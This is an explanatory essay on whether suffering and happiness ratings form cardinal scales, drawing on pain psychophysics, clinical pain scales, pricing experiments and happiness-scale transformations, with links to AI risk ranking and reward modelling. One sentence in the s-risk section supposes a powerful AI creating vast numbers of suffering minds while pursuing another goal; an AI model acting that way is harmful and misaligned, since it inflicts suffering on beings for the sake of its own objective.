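# The Intensity Scale of Suffering in AI Risk Priorities and Value Specification

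## What it means to put suffering on a scale

A kidney stone hurts more than a stubbed toe, and hospitals, happiness researchers and moral philosophers all put numbers on such differences, often from 0 to 10. Valence is the felt goodness or badness of an experience, and hedonic intensity is how strong that feeling is while it lasts. Economists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether intensity comes in units that anyone could add up or compare between people. The question is now relevant to artificial intelligence because some researchers rank the dangers of AI by how much suffering each could cause, and developers train AI systems on human judgments of what is better and worse.

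Take a choice between ten hours of pain at 3 out of 10 and one hour at 9 out of 10. If every point on the scale stands for the same amount of pain, the total is hours times rating: 10 × 3 = 30 against 1 × 9 = 9. The long, mild pain is more than three times as bad. Now suppose that each extra point multiplies the pain by a fixed factor b, so that an hour at rating r contributes b^r. The totals become 10 × b³ and b⁹, and the short pain is worse when

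b⁹ > 10 × b³, so b⁶ > 10, so b > 10^(1/6) ≈ 1.47.

At b = 1.3 the long pain still comes out worse, with a total of about 22 against 10.6 for the short pain. At b = 2 the totals are 80 and 512, so the short pain comes out worse, even though the ratings have not changed.

The formula b^r gives the wrong value at zero. Since b⁰ = 1, an hour without pain would count as one unit of pain, and 513 painless hours would outweigh the hour at 9 if b = 2. A usable model needs an offset, such as b^r − 1, which is zero when r = 0. That choice lowers the tipping point from 1.47 to about 1.36.

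### Order, gaps and ratios

Whether this arithmetic is meaningful depends on the kind of scale. An ordinal scale shows only order, so 9 means more than 3, but not how much more. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose classification of scales is reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, gave the hardness of minerals as an example. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. A ratio scale, such as length or Kelvin temperature, also has a zero that means "none", and "twice as much" makes sense only on this kind of scale. Interval and ratio scales are both called cardinal.

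Comparing averages requires more than the order of the values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which one pair of options has the values 2 and 4 and another has 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers represent only order, we can relabel the 5 as a 10, and the second pair then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

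Multiplying intensity by hours also requires a scale on which zero means no pain. Suppose people use a pain scale with equal steps but rate no pain at 2.5. After subtracting 2.5 from each rating, the long pain amounts to 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the short one to 6.5, so their order reverses even though the scale is not exponential.

### From a feeling to a number

The rule by which a felt intensity becomes a number on a questionnaire is the reporting function. Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*, introduced the idea to correct a mistake in economics. Surveys show that reported happiness rises with income more and more slowly, and many researchers had concluded that happiness itself does so. Oswald wrote reported happiness R at income y as r(h(y)), where h is actual happiness and r the reporting function. Differentiating twice gives

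R″(y) = r″(h) × h′(y)² + r′(h) × h″(y).

The first term on the right depends on how people use the survey form, and the second depends on how happiness responds to money. A survey measures only their sum. If people become reluctant to use the top of the scale as they grow happier, the curve bends even when each extra pound adds as much happiness as the last.

To isolate the reporting function, Oswald studied height, which people can feel and researchers can measure. At Warwick University, 219 students marked how tall they felt, relative to their own gender, on an unnumbered line from "very short" to "very tall", and researchers then measured their height. Within each sex, the marks rose with height in a nearly straight line, with a correlation of about 0.8.

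That is encouraging, but height is an easy case. Within each sex, the tallest student was at most about a third taller than the shortest, and a logarithmic curve is hard to tell from a straight line over such a narrow range. If the worst pains are a hundred times as intense as mild ones, the two curves would differ enormously. The men also placed themselves higher on the scale than the women did (6.0 against 4.9 on average), although the question asked both to compare themselves with their own sex. So two groups can each use a scale in equal steps and still mean different things by the same number.

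Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, sets two separate conditions for ratings to be cardinal across people. Scale use must be linear (equal steps) and comparable (your 7 is my 7). Comparability is doubtful for pain. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash*, a 7 from someone with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, probably reflects far more intense pain than a 7 from a child with a scraped knee.

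Plant is nonetheless fairly optimistic about happiness surveys. People who answer a survey want to be understood, and readers would most naturally assume that the steps on the scale are equal. Someone who used it like the Richter scale for earthquakes, where each point means ten times more, could not expect a stranger to guess that. Random differences in how people use the scale cancel out in a large sample, so only systematic ones distort the results. Plant concludes that the remaining distortions are probably too small to overturn much. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) are less trusting in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*. They used long interviews to examine how people arrive at their answers, and they question whether linearity and comparability hold. Even if Plant is right about everyday happiness, the pain example shows that slight curvature can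 reverse a comparison between mild and severe pain.

### Four questions that run together

People who disagree about "the scale of suffering" are often answering different questions:

1. Does felt intensity have units at all, or only an order?
2. Are people's reports linear in the intensity they feel?
3. How are intensities distributed, that is, how common are severe experiences compared with mild ones?
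4. How does moral badness depend on intensity?

The factor b in the pain example could come from the answer to question 2 or to question 4. People may compress a wide range of pain into ten points, so that the step from 8 to 9 covers more pain than the step from 2 to 3. Or the ratings may be linear, and a moral weighting function (a rule that turns intensity into badness) may make badness rise faster than intensity. The arithmetic is the same either way, but experiments on pain reports could settle only how people use the scale, not how much moral weight severe pain should get. Anyone who assumes both curves at once should have a separate argument for each, because otherwise they count the same severity twice.

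A claim about the range of pain intensity is also easily mistaken for a claim about its distribution. Suppose pain doubles with every point, so that a 10 is 512 times as intense as a 1, and each rating from 2 to 10 is a third as common as the one below it. Hours at 10 then account for under 1% of all the pain. Now suppose each rating is three quarters as common as the one below it. Hours at 10 then make up about 2% of the time and about 34% of the pain. The range is 512 to 1 in both cases, but only the second has what writers on this subject call a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are common enough to supply a large share of the total. The thesis of heavy-tailed valence, that real experience is distributed this way, therefore needs evidence about how common the worst moments are as well as how bad they get.

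### Utilities that come from gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to turn a ranking into a cardinal scale, and people sometimes cite their method as if it settled whether suffering has units. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose we offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the lottery seems exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the scale. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, every other value is fixed. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4.

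These utilities are cardinal, but they measure choice under risk. Imagine someone who is indifferent between an hour of moderate pain for certain and a 10% chance of an hour of severe pain, with no pain otherwise. Their utilities rate severe pain as ten times as bad as moderate pain. Severe pain may feel ten times as bad to them, but they would make the same choices if it felt only five times as bad and they dreaded the gamble.

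According to *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016), utilities are fixed only "relatively", within a format that ranks lotteries by their average utility. Ranking them by the exponential of that average would give the same order, so preferences alone do not determine the format. A change of format can matter in practice. When Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) derived the utility of money from risky choices, analysing the data by expected utility produced the well-known inconsistencies. These inconsistencies disappeared under prospect theory, a rival model of how people treat risk.

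Choices can also fail to reflect feelings at all. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight of an outcome in a choice, from experienced utility, how it feels. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. Because the patient forgets the shock every day, they have no preference between the toasters. Healthy people do something similar. In one experiment, 32 volunteers held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 69% chose to repeat it, apparently because it ended less badly.

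So it is a mistake to answer doubts about adding up welfare by pointing to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The forum post *The ordinal utility argument against effective altruism* makes this mistake in defending comparisons between the beneficiaries of different charities. Their method doesn't provide a way to compare welfare between people, a point the essay *VNM expected utility theory* makes well in the heading "Sharing decision utility is sharing power, not welfare". Two travellers may have identical preferences even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option.

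### Time in place of chance

Kahneman and colleagues offer a method closer to the pain example, using hours instead of odds. It requires a recognisable neutral point and moment-by-moment ratings, which need only show order. It assumes that adding a neutral stretch of time to an episode does not change its value, that improving a moment never makes the whole worse, and that swapping one part of an episode for a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. If these assumptions hold, the total value of an episode is the sum over time of a function v of the ratings, with v(0) = 0. The function is fixed except for its unit, so it gives a ratio scale. Judging ten hours at 3 to be exactly as bad as one hour at 9 implies that v(9) = 10 × v(3), which means b ≈ 1.47 in the simple exponential model.

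The assumptions are open to dispute. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems in treating each stretch of time separately and in ignoring the order of moments. Another problem is practical, since people who look back on pain hardly register how long it lasted. Kahneman and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.03 between the duration of a colonoscopy and patients' overall evaluation of it, even though the procedures varied widely in length. The trade-off between hours and intensity therefore has to come from someone's considered judgment. But v then reflects both that person's view of how much severe pain matters and any nonlinearity in the ratings, which mixes up questions 2 and 4 again.

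The recipe also doesn't supply a unit that people share. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, show that without one, comparing sums can give different answers depending on the units chosen. If Peter gets 5 from option A and 4 from option B, while Paul gets 2 and 3, the totals tie at 7. But Peter's unit is arbitrary, so we could just as well multiply his numbers by 100, and then A wins by 502 to 403. Multiplying people's values together avoids the problem as long as everyone is better off than neutral. For groups in which some are happy and others suffer, Skyrms and Narens found no sensible rule.

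### Whether trade-offs create the unit

A more basic objection is that the unit may come from comparing the experiences rather than from the experiences themselves. Someone who has to choose between a headache and a humiliation must put both on one scale to act. Suppose three headaches and three humiliations are each ordered from mild to severe, with no further fact about how large the gaps are or how the two sets compare. A brain that learns from reward and punishment will still settle on some exchange rate between them, and altering one connection between the parts that feel and the parts that learn would change that rate without changing the feelings. The trade-offs would therefore look cardinal whether or not the experiences themselves were. Knutsson (2016) has a related suspicion that calling a pain more intense than some pleasure is already partly a judgment about how bad the pain is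 and how good the pleasure is.

The numbers on any scale of suffering depend partly on the method used to measure it, so the test of whether they reflect a real magnitude is whether independent methods agree. Mercury and gas thermometers work differently, and their agreement is evidence that temperature is real. Suffering could be measured through choices between gambles, trade-offs between intensity and duration, and direct judgments of how much worse one pain is than another. If all three methods spaced a set of pains in the same way, a real magnitude would be the simplest explanation. Such a magnitude could exist even though people cannot say whether a burn is four or six times as bad as a scratch, just as mountains have weights even though most people could not say how many times heavier one is than another.

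The reply is strongest for one kind of pain in one person. It is weaker for comparisons between kinds of experience, because all the instruments rely on the same person's judgment, and their agreement might show only that the person values things consistently. Comparisons between different minds also need a shared unit. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest differences in pleasure or pain that a subject can notice, and this is still the main candidate. Knutsson objects that someone who notices twice as many steps may simply discriminate more finely, without suffering twice as much. The same objection would apply to an artificial mind designed to register tiny increments.

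### Where the scale enters decisions about AI

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, though writers dispute the exact definition. One fear is that a powerful AI system could create vast numbers of suffering minds while pursuing some other goal. To rank such futures, one has to weigh how many minds suffer and for how long against how intensely they suffer. To judge whether a future is good or bad on balance, one also needs an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Knutsson argues that this would require measuring both on a single ratio scale that holds across individuals.

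Preference learning trains an AI system on records of which of two options people prefer. Developers commonly fit a reward model, which gives each output a score, using the Bradley–Terry formula to relate the gap between two scores to the chance that people pick the higher-scoring output. Baccelli and Mongin trace a similar route to cardinal utility through the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes. On this approach, if people choose w over x more reliably than they choose y over z, the utility gap between w and x is larger than the gap between y and z. Such a gap measures how reliably people choose, and treating it as a measure of how much worse one option would feel requires a further assumption.

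## Whether a pain rating of 8 means twice the pain of a 4

Drug trials often measure pain with a visual analogue scale, a line (usually 100 mm long) that runs from "no pain" to "pain as bad as it could be". The patient marks a point on the line, and a researcher measures its distance from the painless end. Many clinics ask for a number from 0 to 10 instead, and people tend to treat an 8 as equivalent to a mark at 80 mm. Researchers have disagreed since at least the 1980s about whether an 8 means twice as much pain as a 4, or just more.

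Much of the evidence comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In magnitude estimation, people give each stimulus a number in proportion to how strong it feels. In ratio judgment, they compare two stimuli and say how many times stronger one feels. S. S. Stevens, whose classification of scales came up earlier, found that such reports usually follow a power law,

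ψ = k × Sⁿ,

where S is the strength of the stimulus, ψ the reported sensation and k a constant that sets the unit. Doubling the stimulus multiplies the sensation by 2ⁿ, so an exponent n above 1 means that sensation grows faster than its cause.

### Heat on the forearm

In *The validation of visual analogue scales as ratio scale measures*, Price, McGrath and colleagues (1983) pressed a plate heated to 43, 45, 47, 48, 49 or 51 °C against the forearms of chronic pain patients and healthy volunteers for five seconds at a time. Participants marked how intense the sensation was and, separately, how unpleasant it was. The marks followed power functions with exponents of 2.1 for intensity and 3.8 for unpleasantness, and results were similar in the two groups.

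To interpret these exponents, we need to know where the stimulus starts. Doubling 43 °C would give 86 °C, which would scald. Lautenbacher, Moltner and Strian (1992), in *Psychophysical features of the transition from pure heat perception to heat pain*, explain that Price's group counted degrees above the plate's resting temperature of 34 or 35 °C. Counting from 35, the coolest plate was 8 degrees up and the hottest 16, which is exactly double. The multipliers are therefore

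2^2.1 ≈ 4.3 for intensity and 2^3.8 ≈ 13.9 for unpleasantness.

If we take the marks at face value, the hottest plate felt about 4 times as intense as the coolest and about 14 times as unpleasant. The unpleasantness ratio matters more for suffering because unpleasantness is closer to what hedonic intensity means.

Some published ratios are much larger. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, of the Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates the suffering of farmed animals, report that people exposed to 43–51 °C judged the worst pain to be 4,000 to 25,000 times as intense as the mildest. The 1983 exponents don't produce ratios that large. Raising 51 to the power 2.1 gives about 3,900, so the lower figure may come from counting Celsius degrees from zero, which compares a 51 °C plate with one at 1 °C. Schuck-Paim and colleagues also say that the hardest electric shock can feel over 3,000 times worse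 than the mildest. An exponent of 3.5 gives that ratio for a tenfold increase in current, but Lautenbacher and colleagues list exponents for shocks ranging from 0.7 to 3.5, and the more recent studies they cite cluster between 1.0 and 1.5. With an exponent of 1.5, the same increase in current makes the pain about 32 times worse.

Even the modest exponents for heat may be too high. Most people feel no pain until well above 35 °C, and Lautenbacher and colleagues argue that starting the count so low makes the curve look steeper than it is. Suppose pain begins at 45 °C and then rises in a straight line. A plate at 51 °C is 6 degrees above that threshold and one at 47 °C is 2 degrees above, so the hotter one hurts three times as much. Counted from 35 °C, though, the stimulus has risen only from 12 degrees to 16. To turn that into a threefold increase in pain, the power law needs an exponent of

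log 3 / log(16/12) ≈ 3.8.

A perfectly straight line can therefore produce the same exponent as Price's steeper curve.

Lautenbacher and colleagues tested this idea on 25 healthy people, using nine temperatures within 1.6 °C of each person's pain threshold. A power function with an exponent of about 1.9 fitted the pooled ratings well. Two straight lines that met at the threshold fitted them equally well, rising about 17 points per degree below it and 26 above. The median threshold was 45.4 °C, so many people probably felt no pain from Price's coolest plate.

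### When patients say the pain has halved

The exponents describe how marks depend on temperature but don't show whether marks are proportional to pain. To test that, Price's group asked participants to estimate the ratio between the pain from two plates, such as 47 and 49 °C, and the fitted curves predicted their estimates. With temperature measured in degrees above 35 °C, the curves make the 49 °C plate about 1.4 times as intense and 1.8 times as unpleasant as the 47 °C plate.

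Myles and Urquhart (2005), in *The Linearity of the Visual Analogue Scale*, studied 22 hospital patients in severe pain. Each patient marked their pain on a line, received painkillers, and made a new mark when they felt the pain had halved. The average mark fell from 84 mm to 42 mm, and the average ratio of a patient's second mark to the first was 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.57. Once the patients had satisfactory relief, they estimated that 77% of their pain had gone, and the average mark was 21 mm, a quarter of its starting value.

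In 1999, Myles and colleagues asked 52 postoperative patients where pain twice as bad as their current pain would fall on the line, and had them mark the line again when they felt their pain had halved. They concluded that the scale was linear for mild to moderate pain.

These results rule out some extreme views. If each point on a 0–10 scale doubled the pain, a patient who started at 8.4 and judged "half" correctly would move to about 7.4. The patients in severe pain moved to 4.2 on average, so under the doubling model they used "half" for a fall to about a twentieth of the original pain. The results also suggest that the scale starts near zero. If patients used equal steps but put "no pain" at 25 mm, they would have marked half of an 84 mm pain at about 55 mm, rather than 42 mm.

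A gentler curve is much harder to rule out. If a patient's marks and their sense of "half" both follow the square root of the pain they feel, their pain must fall to a quarter before they call it half, yet the mark still drops from 84 to 42. More generally, if both follow pain raised to the power k, the patient says "half" when pain has fallen to 2^(−1/k) of its starting level, and the mark is at 42 whatever k is. A patient who remembers the first mark could also aim for half of it. So the experiment shows that people use the line and the word "half" consistently, but not that either is proportional to the pain they feel.

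The same gap affects the ratio judgments of heat. Price's group also had chronic pain patients choose heated plates that felt as painful as their own condition, and the choices agreed with their pain ratings. That supports using one scale for both chronic pain and heat pain. But matching can show only that two pains are equal, not how far apart unequal pains are.

### A conversion table for pain

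Kersten, White and Tennant (2014), in *Is the Pain Visual Analogue Scale Linear and Responsive to Change?*, took a different approach. They studied 221 people waiting for hip or knee replacements, who marked a line once a day for a week. They analysed the marks with the Rasch model, a statistical model familiar from educational testing. In an exam, it gives the chance that a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly as

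P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

For pain, θ is the person's pain level, and each small step along the line is a hurdle with its own δ, the level at which a mark on either side of that step is equally likely. If the data fit the model, θ has equal units, and researchers can convert raw marks into it. Kersten and colleagues removed 15 people whose answers did not fit, and then produced a conversion table. Some of its values, scaled to a 100 mm line, are:

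| Raw mark (mm) | Converted value (mm) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 27 |
| 20 | 35 |
| 40 | 45 |
| 60 | 53 |
| 80 | 64 |
| 90 | 72 |
| 100 | 100 |

On this conversion, the step from 40 to 80 covers 18 units and the step from 80 to 100 covers 36. The converted value for a mark of 80 is 1.4 times that for a mark of 40, but this ratio has no real meaning because the Rasch model produces a scale with equal units but no true zero.

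This affects how clinical trials measure improvement. On a standard measure of change, raw marks overstated the improvement in the study by 59%. Kersten and colleagues also recalculated a trial of two knee operations, in which marks had changed by 23 and 27 mm. After conversion, the changes were 7 and 8 mm. Doctors often treat a 13 mm drop as the smallest worthwhile improvement, but from the same starting point that drop converts to about 5 mm, so both changes still exceed it. The conversion mainly affects comparisons between patients who start at different levels.

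Some of those comparisons are hard to believe. According to the table, going from 100 to 90 is nearly as big an improvement as going from 80 to 20 (28 units against 29). Yet Myles and Urquhart's patients, who went from 84 to 21, said about three quarters of their pain had gone. The model may be stretching both ends of the scale because it fits unlimited pain levels to a line of fixed length. That is likelier than the last centimetre covering an enormous amount of pain. The bottom of the table is also based on little data, since people could join the study only if they had marked at least 30 mm beforehand.

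The stretching also doesn't fit an exponential scale, which would make steps larger only towards the top. In another finding that Kersten and colleagues cite, people with injured limbs needed a drop of about 13 mm for the change to matter if their pain was mild, and 28 mm if it was severe. If each millimetre near the top covered more pain, a smaller drop should have been enough for those in severe pain. The figures fit better with people judging relief as a proportion of their initial pain.

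### The exchange of 2012

Kersten's group had argued from an earlier Rasch analysis that visual analogue scales show only the order of pain levels. Price, Staud and Robinson (2012), in *How should we use the visual analogue scale (VAS) in rehabilitation outcomes?*, warned of "destructive consequences for pain measurement" if people believed this. They cited five studies, including both of Myles's, in which ratio judgments of pain matched marks on the line.

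They did not extend this defence to the 0–10 number scale, which in their view has no clear zero, produces artificially high ratings for weak pain, and predicts ratio judgments badly. So even the strongest defenders of the line scale would not say that a spoken 8 means twice the pain of a spoken 4.

In their reply under the same title, Kersten, Küçükdeveci and Tennant (2012) objected that Celsius temperatures cannot produce a ratio scale because 0 °C is an arbitrary zero. This objection fails as stated because Price's group measured degrees above a fixed baseline, and a rise of 16 degrees is twice a rise of 8. However, choosing a different baseline gives a different exponent, as Lautenbacher's work shows.

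Kersten and colleagues also objected to drawing conclusions about the whole scale from a narrow range in its middle. This objection is fair for the heat experiments and for the 1999 patients, whose pain was mild to moderate, but less fair for the 2005 patients, whose marks went from 84 to 21.

Their last argument was that the Rasch model is a probabilistic version of additive conjoint measurement, a mathematical theory that specifies when data about order alone are enough to establish a quantity with equal units. They challenged Price to refute the theory, but he could accept it and still doubt their conclusion. θ has equal units because the model assumes a particular formula linking θ to the chance of each answer. If pain were an exponential function of θ, a different formula would fit the same marks equally well. Baccelli and Mongin's point about lotteries applies here too, since the data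 don't determine the format.

### Putting words on the line

Verbal ratings add another layer. Wallenstein, Heidrich and colleagues (1980), in *Clinical evaluation of mild analgesics*, had patients describe their pain in words and mark it on a line at the same time. Schuck-Paim and colleagues list the word categories as running from 2 ("just noticeable") through 4 ("mild") to 8 ("excruciating"). If x is the category and y the mark, the best-fitting curves were

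y = 0.99 × x^2.99 for postoperative pain and y = 1.19 × x^2.14 for chronic cancer pain.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues treat y as felt intensity, and infer that the worst category is 94 to 496 times as intense as the lowest. But y is a position on the line, and x is a word's place in a list. The steep curves show that the words are unevenly spaced along the line, but they don't measure how much pain a word or a mark stands for. The comparison also starts at category 1, which is below "just noticeable". If it starts at category 3 ("weak") instead, the ratios fall to about 8 for cancer pain and 19 for postoperative pain. The top of the postoperative curve is also suspect, because on a 100-point line it would pass the end before reaching category 5 ("moderate").

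The difference between the two patient groups is more informative than the exponents. People with chronic cancer pain placed "strong", "severe" and "excruciating" lower on the line than postoperative patients did. Wallenstein and colleagues took this as a sign that the groups interpreted pain in light of different experiences. Lund, Lundeberg and colleagues (2005), in *Lack of interchangeability between visual analogue and verbal rating pain scales*, likewise found that marks for different words overlapped in every patient group they studied, so words and marks don't correspond one to one.

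### A price for pain

*Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in Zurich that asked people to put a price on pain, whereas all of the methods above ask people to describe it. Each of 330 healthy participants received one painful stimulus and rated it on three standard scales. They then made a series of choices between 10 Swiss francs with no further pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. Someone who refused 17.50 francs with pain but accepted 20 had priced the pain at 10 francs, the extra money over the painless option. The choices had real consequences because the computer picked one at random at the end and carried it out.

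In the heat experiment, 58 people felt a plate at 48 °C and 57 felt one at 50 °C. Two other experiments compared a weaker with a stronger electric shock, and a numbing cream with a placebo before a 50 °C plate. The average results were:

| Experiment | Price in francs, less against more pain | Mark on the line, less against more pain |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 5.59 against 16.43 | 45 against 57 |
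| Heat | 4.53 against 18.11 | 40 against 52 |
| Cream against placebo | 5.19 against 20.66 | 63 against 56 |

Prices separated the groups far better than the standard scales did. In the cream experiment, people given the numbing cream even rated their pain higher on the standard scales than people given the placebo. Almost all of those given the numbing cream thought they had received the placebo, perhaps because they expected a real painkiller to remove the pain completely. Garagnani and colleagues suggest that this disappointment raised their ratings, though it did not affect their prices.

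The average mark was 1.3 times as high for the hotter plate, close to the ratio of 1.35 that Price's intensity curve gives for 48 and 50 °C. His unpleasantness curve gives 1.7. The price was 4 times as high for the hotter plate, so either marks on the line greatly understate the difference in how bad the two plates felt, or prices exaggerate it.

Money has one advantage here, because it has a true zero. If D is how bad a pain is for someone and λ is how much a franc matters to them, the price they put on it is roughly D / λ. When one person prices two pains, λ cancels out, so the ratio of the prices is the ratio of how bad the pains are for that person, at least for small sums. But each person in the Zurich experiments priced only one pain, so there are no such ratios to compare.

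λ doesn't cancel when comparing different people. If a franc matters a tenth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, the rich person will ask ten times as much for the same pain, and a health service that spent its budget by price would treat the rich first. Garagnani and colleagues found that income did not explain their results, but most of their participants were students, and about 60% of those in the heat experiment reported no income. Attitudes to risk matter less than in the lottery method because each choice was between known outcomes, but they could still affect the price if someone feared that the pain would be worse the second time.

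The prices also may not have tracked what each person felt. In the heat experiment, they had almost no correlation with people's own pain thresholds (0.02), although someone who starts to hurt at a lower temperature should presumably ask for more. Prices also correlated weakly with marks on the line: 0.17 for shocks, 0.29 for heat and −0.09 in the cream experiment. Garagnani and colleagues judged each scale by how well it revealed which stimulus a person had received, so a thermometer would have scored perfectly in the heat experiment even though it doesn't measure pain.

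Asking people to trade pain against time avoids the problem of wealth. In a study that Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe, women in labour or just after it preferred two hours of pain at 5 out of 10 to one hour at 10, and 18 hours at 1 to two hours at 9. In each choice, multiplying hours by rating gives the same total for both options, so the women treated a 10 as more than twice as bad as a 5, and a 9 as more than nine times as bad as a 1. This is direct evidence against using the ratings as equal units in decisions, though it doesn't show whether the cause is uneven ratings or a special dislike of severe pain.

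The survey method can also change the ratio. When chronic pain patients answered a paper questionnaire about how many years of life they would give up to avoid pain, their answers made severe pain 6.5 times as bad as mild pain (0.26 against 0.04). In face-to-face interviews, the ratio was only 1.7 (0.27 against 0.16).

### Pain that no laboratory can use

The Zurich experimenters chose temperatures that would not damage the skin, and they describe both levels of pain as moderate. Ethics committees would not allow much more, so claims about agony have to extend curves fitted to milder pain. This is risky because the two models of heat pain are close between 47 °C and 51 °C but diverge at higher temperatures. A straight line from a 45 °C threshold and a power function with an exponent of 3.8 both make 51 °C three times as painful as 47 °C, and at 49 °C they differ by only about 10%. At 60 °C,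 which would burn the skin, the line gives 7.5 times the pain at 47 °C and the power function gives more than 16 times.

Hospital patients do feel worse pain, but the line ends at the worst pain they can imagine, so pains of very different intensity may get similar ratings near the top. Schuck-Paim and colleagues reserve the word "excruciating" for pain that nobody would tolerate for even a few seconds, and doubt that the patients in these studies felt it. Prices would also fail to measure pain that severe. Nobody in Zurich refused the largest sum on offer, but people offered money to repeat the worst pain of their lives might refuse any amount, and we can't tell from a refusal how much worse that pain was.

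## Whether stretching the happiness scale reverses its findings

Researchers can't set a person's happiness to a known level the way they can heat a plate to a known temperature. They mostly have to rely on people's answers to questions such as "How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10?", and they usually average the answers as if the steps between them were equal. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that stretching parts of the scale, while keeping the answers in the same order, can reverse almost any finding based on these averages.

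### Two groups of two people

Suppose both people in group A answer 5, while the two people in group B answer 2 and 9. B has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. Now suppose a one-point difference represents more happiness at the low end of the scale than at the high end, so that a 2 stands for −3, while 5 and 9 keep their values. The answers stay in the same order, but B's average drops to 3, below A's 5.

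A much smaller stretch would reverse the ranking. B leads only because the gap from 5 to 9 is four points, while the gap from 2 to 5 is three. If a 2 counts as less than 1, the lower gap becomes the larger one and A leads.

If B's members had answered 5 and 9, no stretching could have put A ahead, because one member of B would match A's members and the other would beat them. The general condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. B dominates A if, for every answer k, the share of people who answer k or lower is no larger in B than in A, and for at least one k it is smaller. To see why this works, let h(k) be the true value of answer k, and F(k) the share of a group who answer k or lower. Then

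mean of B − mean of A = Σ [h(k+1) − h(k)] × [F_A(k) − F_B(k)].

The first bracket is the length of a step, which stretching can change but never make negative. If the second bracket has the same sign at every step, stretching can't change the sign of the total. In the example, the second bracket changes from −½ for the three steps between 2 and 5 to +½ for the four steps between 5 and 9. With equal steps, the total is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. When a 2 counts as −3, the lower three steps cover 8 units and the total is −4 + 2 = −2.

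### Happiness inside the answer categories

Bond and Lang's argument goes further, because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, explain the method. Bond and Lang assumed that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and that the answers only show which band of the curve a person falls in. They then stretched the whole curve exponentially, replacing happiness h with e^(ch). A group with mean μ and variance σ² has the stretched average

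e^(cμ + c²σ²/2).

As c grows, the variance matters more and more compared with the mean. Groups A and B tie when

c = 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²).

For example, if A has a mean of 6 and a variance of 4, and B has a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 5, they tie at c = 1, where each extra unit of happiness counts 2.7 times as much as the one before. If A had the larger variance, c would be negative and the transformation would stretch the bottom of the scale. Estimated variances are never exactly equal in large samples, so some value of c always reverses the ranking, even when the answers themselves satisfy the dominance condition.

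Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals "highly speculative". The reversals depend on people far out in the tails of the curve, whom the survey can't tell apart from others who gave the same answer. If every observed share moves in the same direction when income rises, nothing in the data suggests that the unseen tail moves the other way. Biology also presumably limits how happy or unhappy a person can be, whereas a bell curve extends indefinitely in both directions.

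This is a good defense of ordinary findings about income or marriage. It is less reassuring for research on suffering, where the tail matters. People in very different states could all choose the bottom category.

### How far the scale has to bend

When a finding fails the dominance condition, we can ask how strange a scale would have to be to reverse it. One of Bond and Lang's examples is the Easterlin paradox, the claim that long-run economic growth does not make a country happier. Between 1973 and 2006, Americans in a national survey rated themselves "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". As average income rose, the share in the bottom category fell, but the share in the top category fell about twice as much. If the steps between categories are equal, average happiness fell slightly. It rose if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as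 the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

That is plausible. Kaiser and Vendrik matched the three answers to a ten-point question from another American survey, and estimated that the lower step was about 1.6 times as large as the upper one. However, the original fall was not statistically significant, and no relabelling of the three answers produced a significant rise. Bond and Lang's method can produce a significant rise, but only if the lower step is about 77 times as large as the upper one.

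Exponential stretching looks even less natural on longer scales. On a scale from 0 to 10, c = 1 makes the last step more than 8,000 times as large as the first. Kaiser and Vendrik consider stretching that extreme implausible, partly because of a Dutch survey by Raphael Studer (2012). People in the survey reported their happiness on both a continuous slider and a ten-point scale. If the slider has equal units, most steps on the ten-point scale were between 0.4 and 1.8 times as large as the step before.

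They then examined 557,999 answers about life satisfaction from a German survey that ran from 1984 to 2015. No relabelling of the scale could reverse the finding that unemployed people are less satisfied. In the simplest analysis, the benefit of a higher income reversed only if each step on the scale was 24 times as large as the one below it. When they compared people with themselves in other years, the factor fell to about 4, and when they also controlled for other circumstances, a reversal became impossible. The only plausible reversal was for having children, which had an estimated effect of practically zero.

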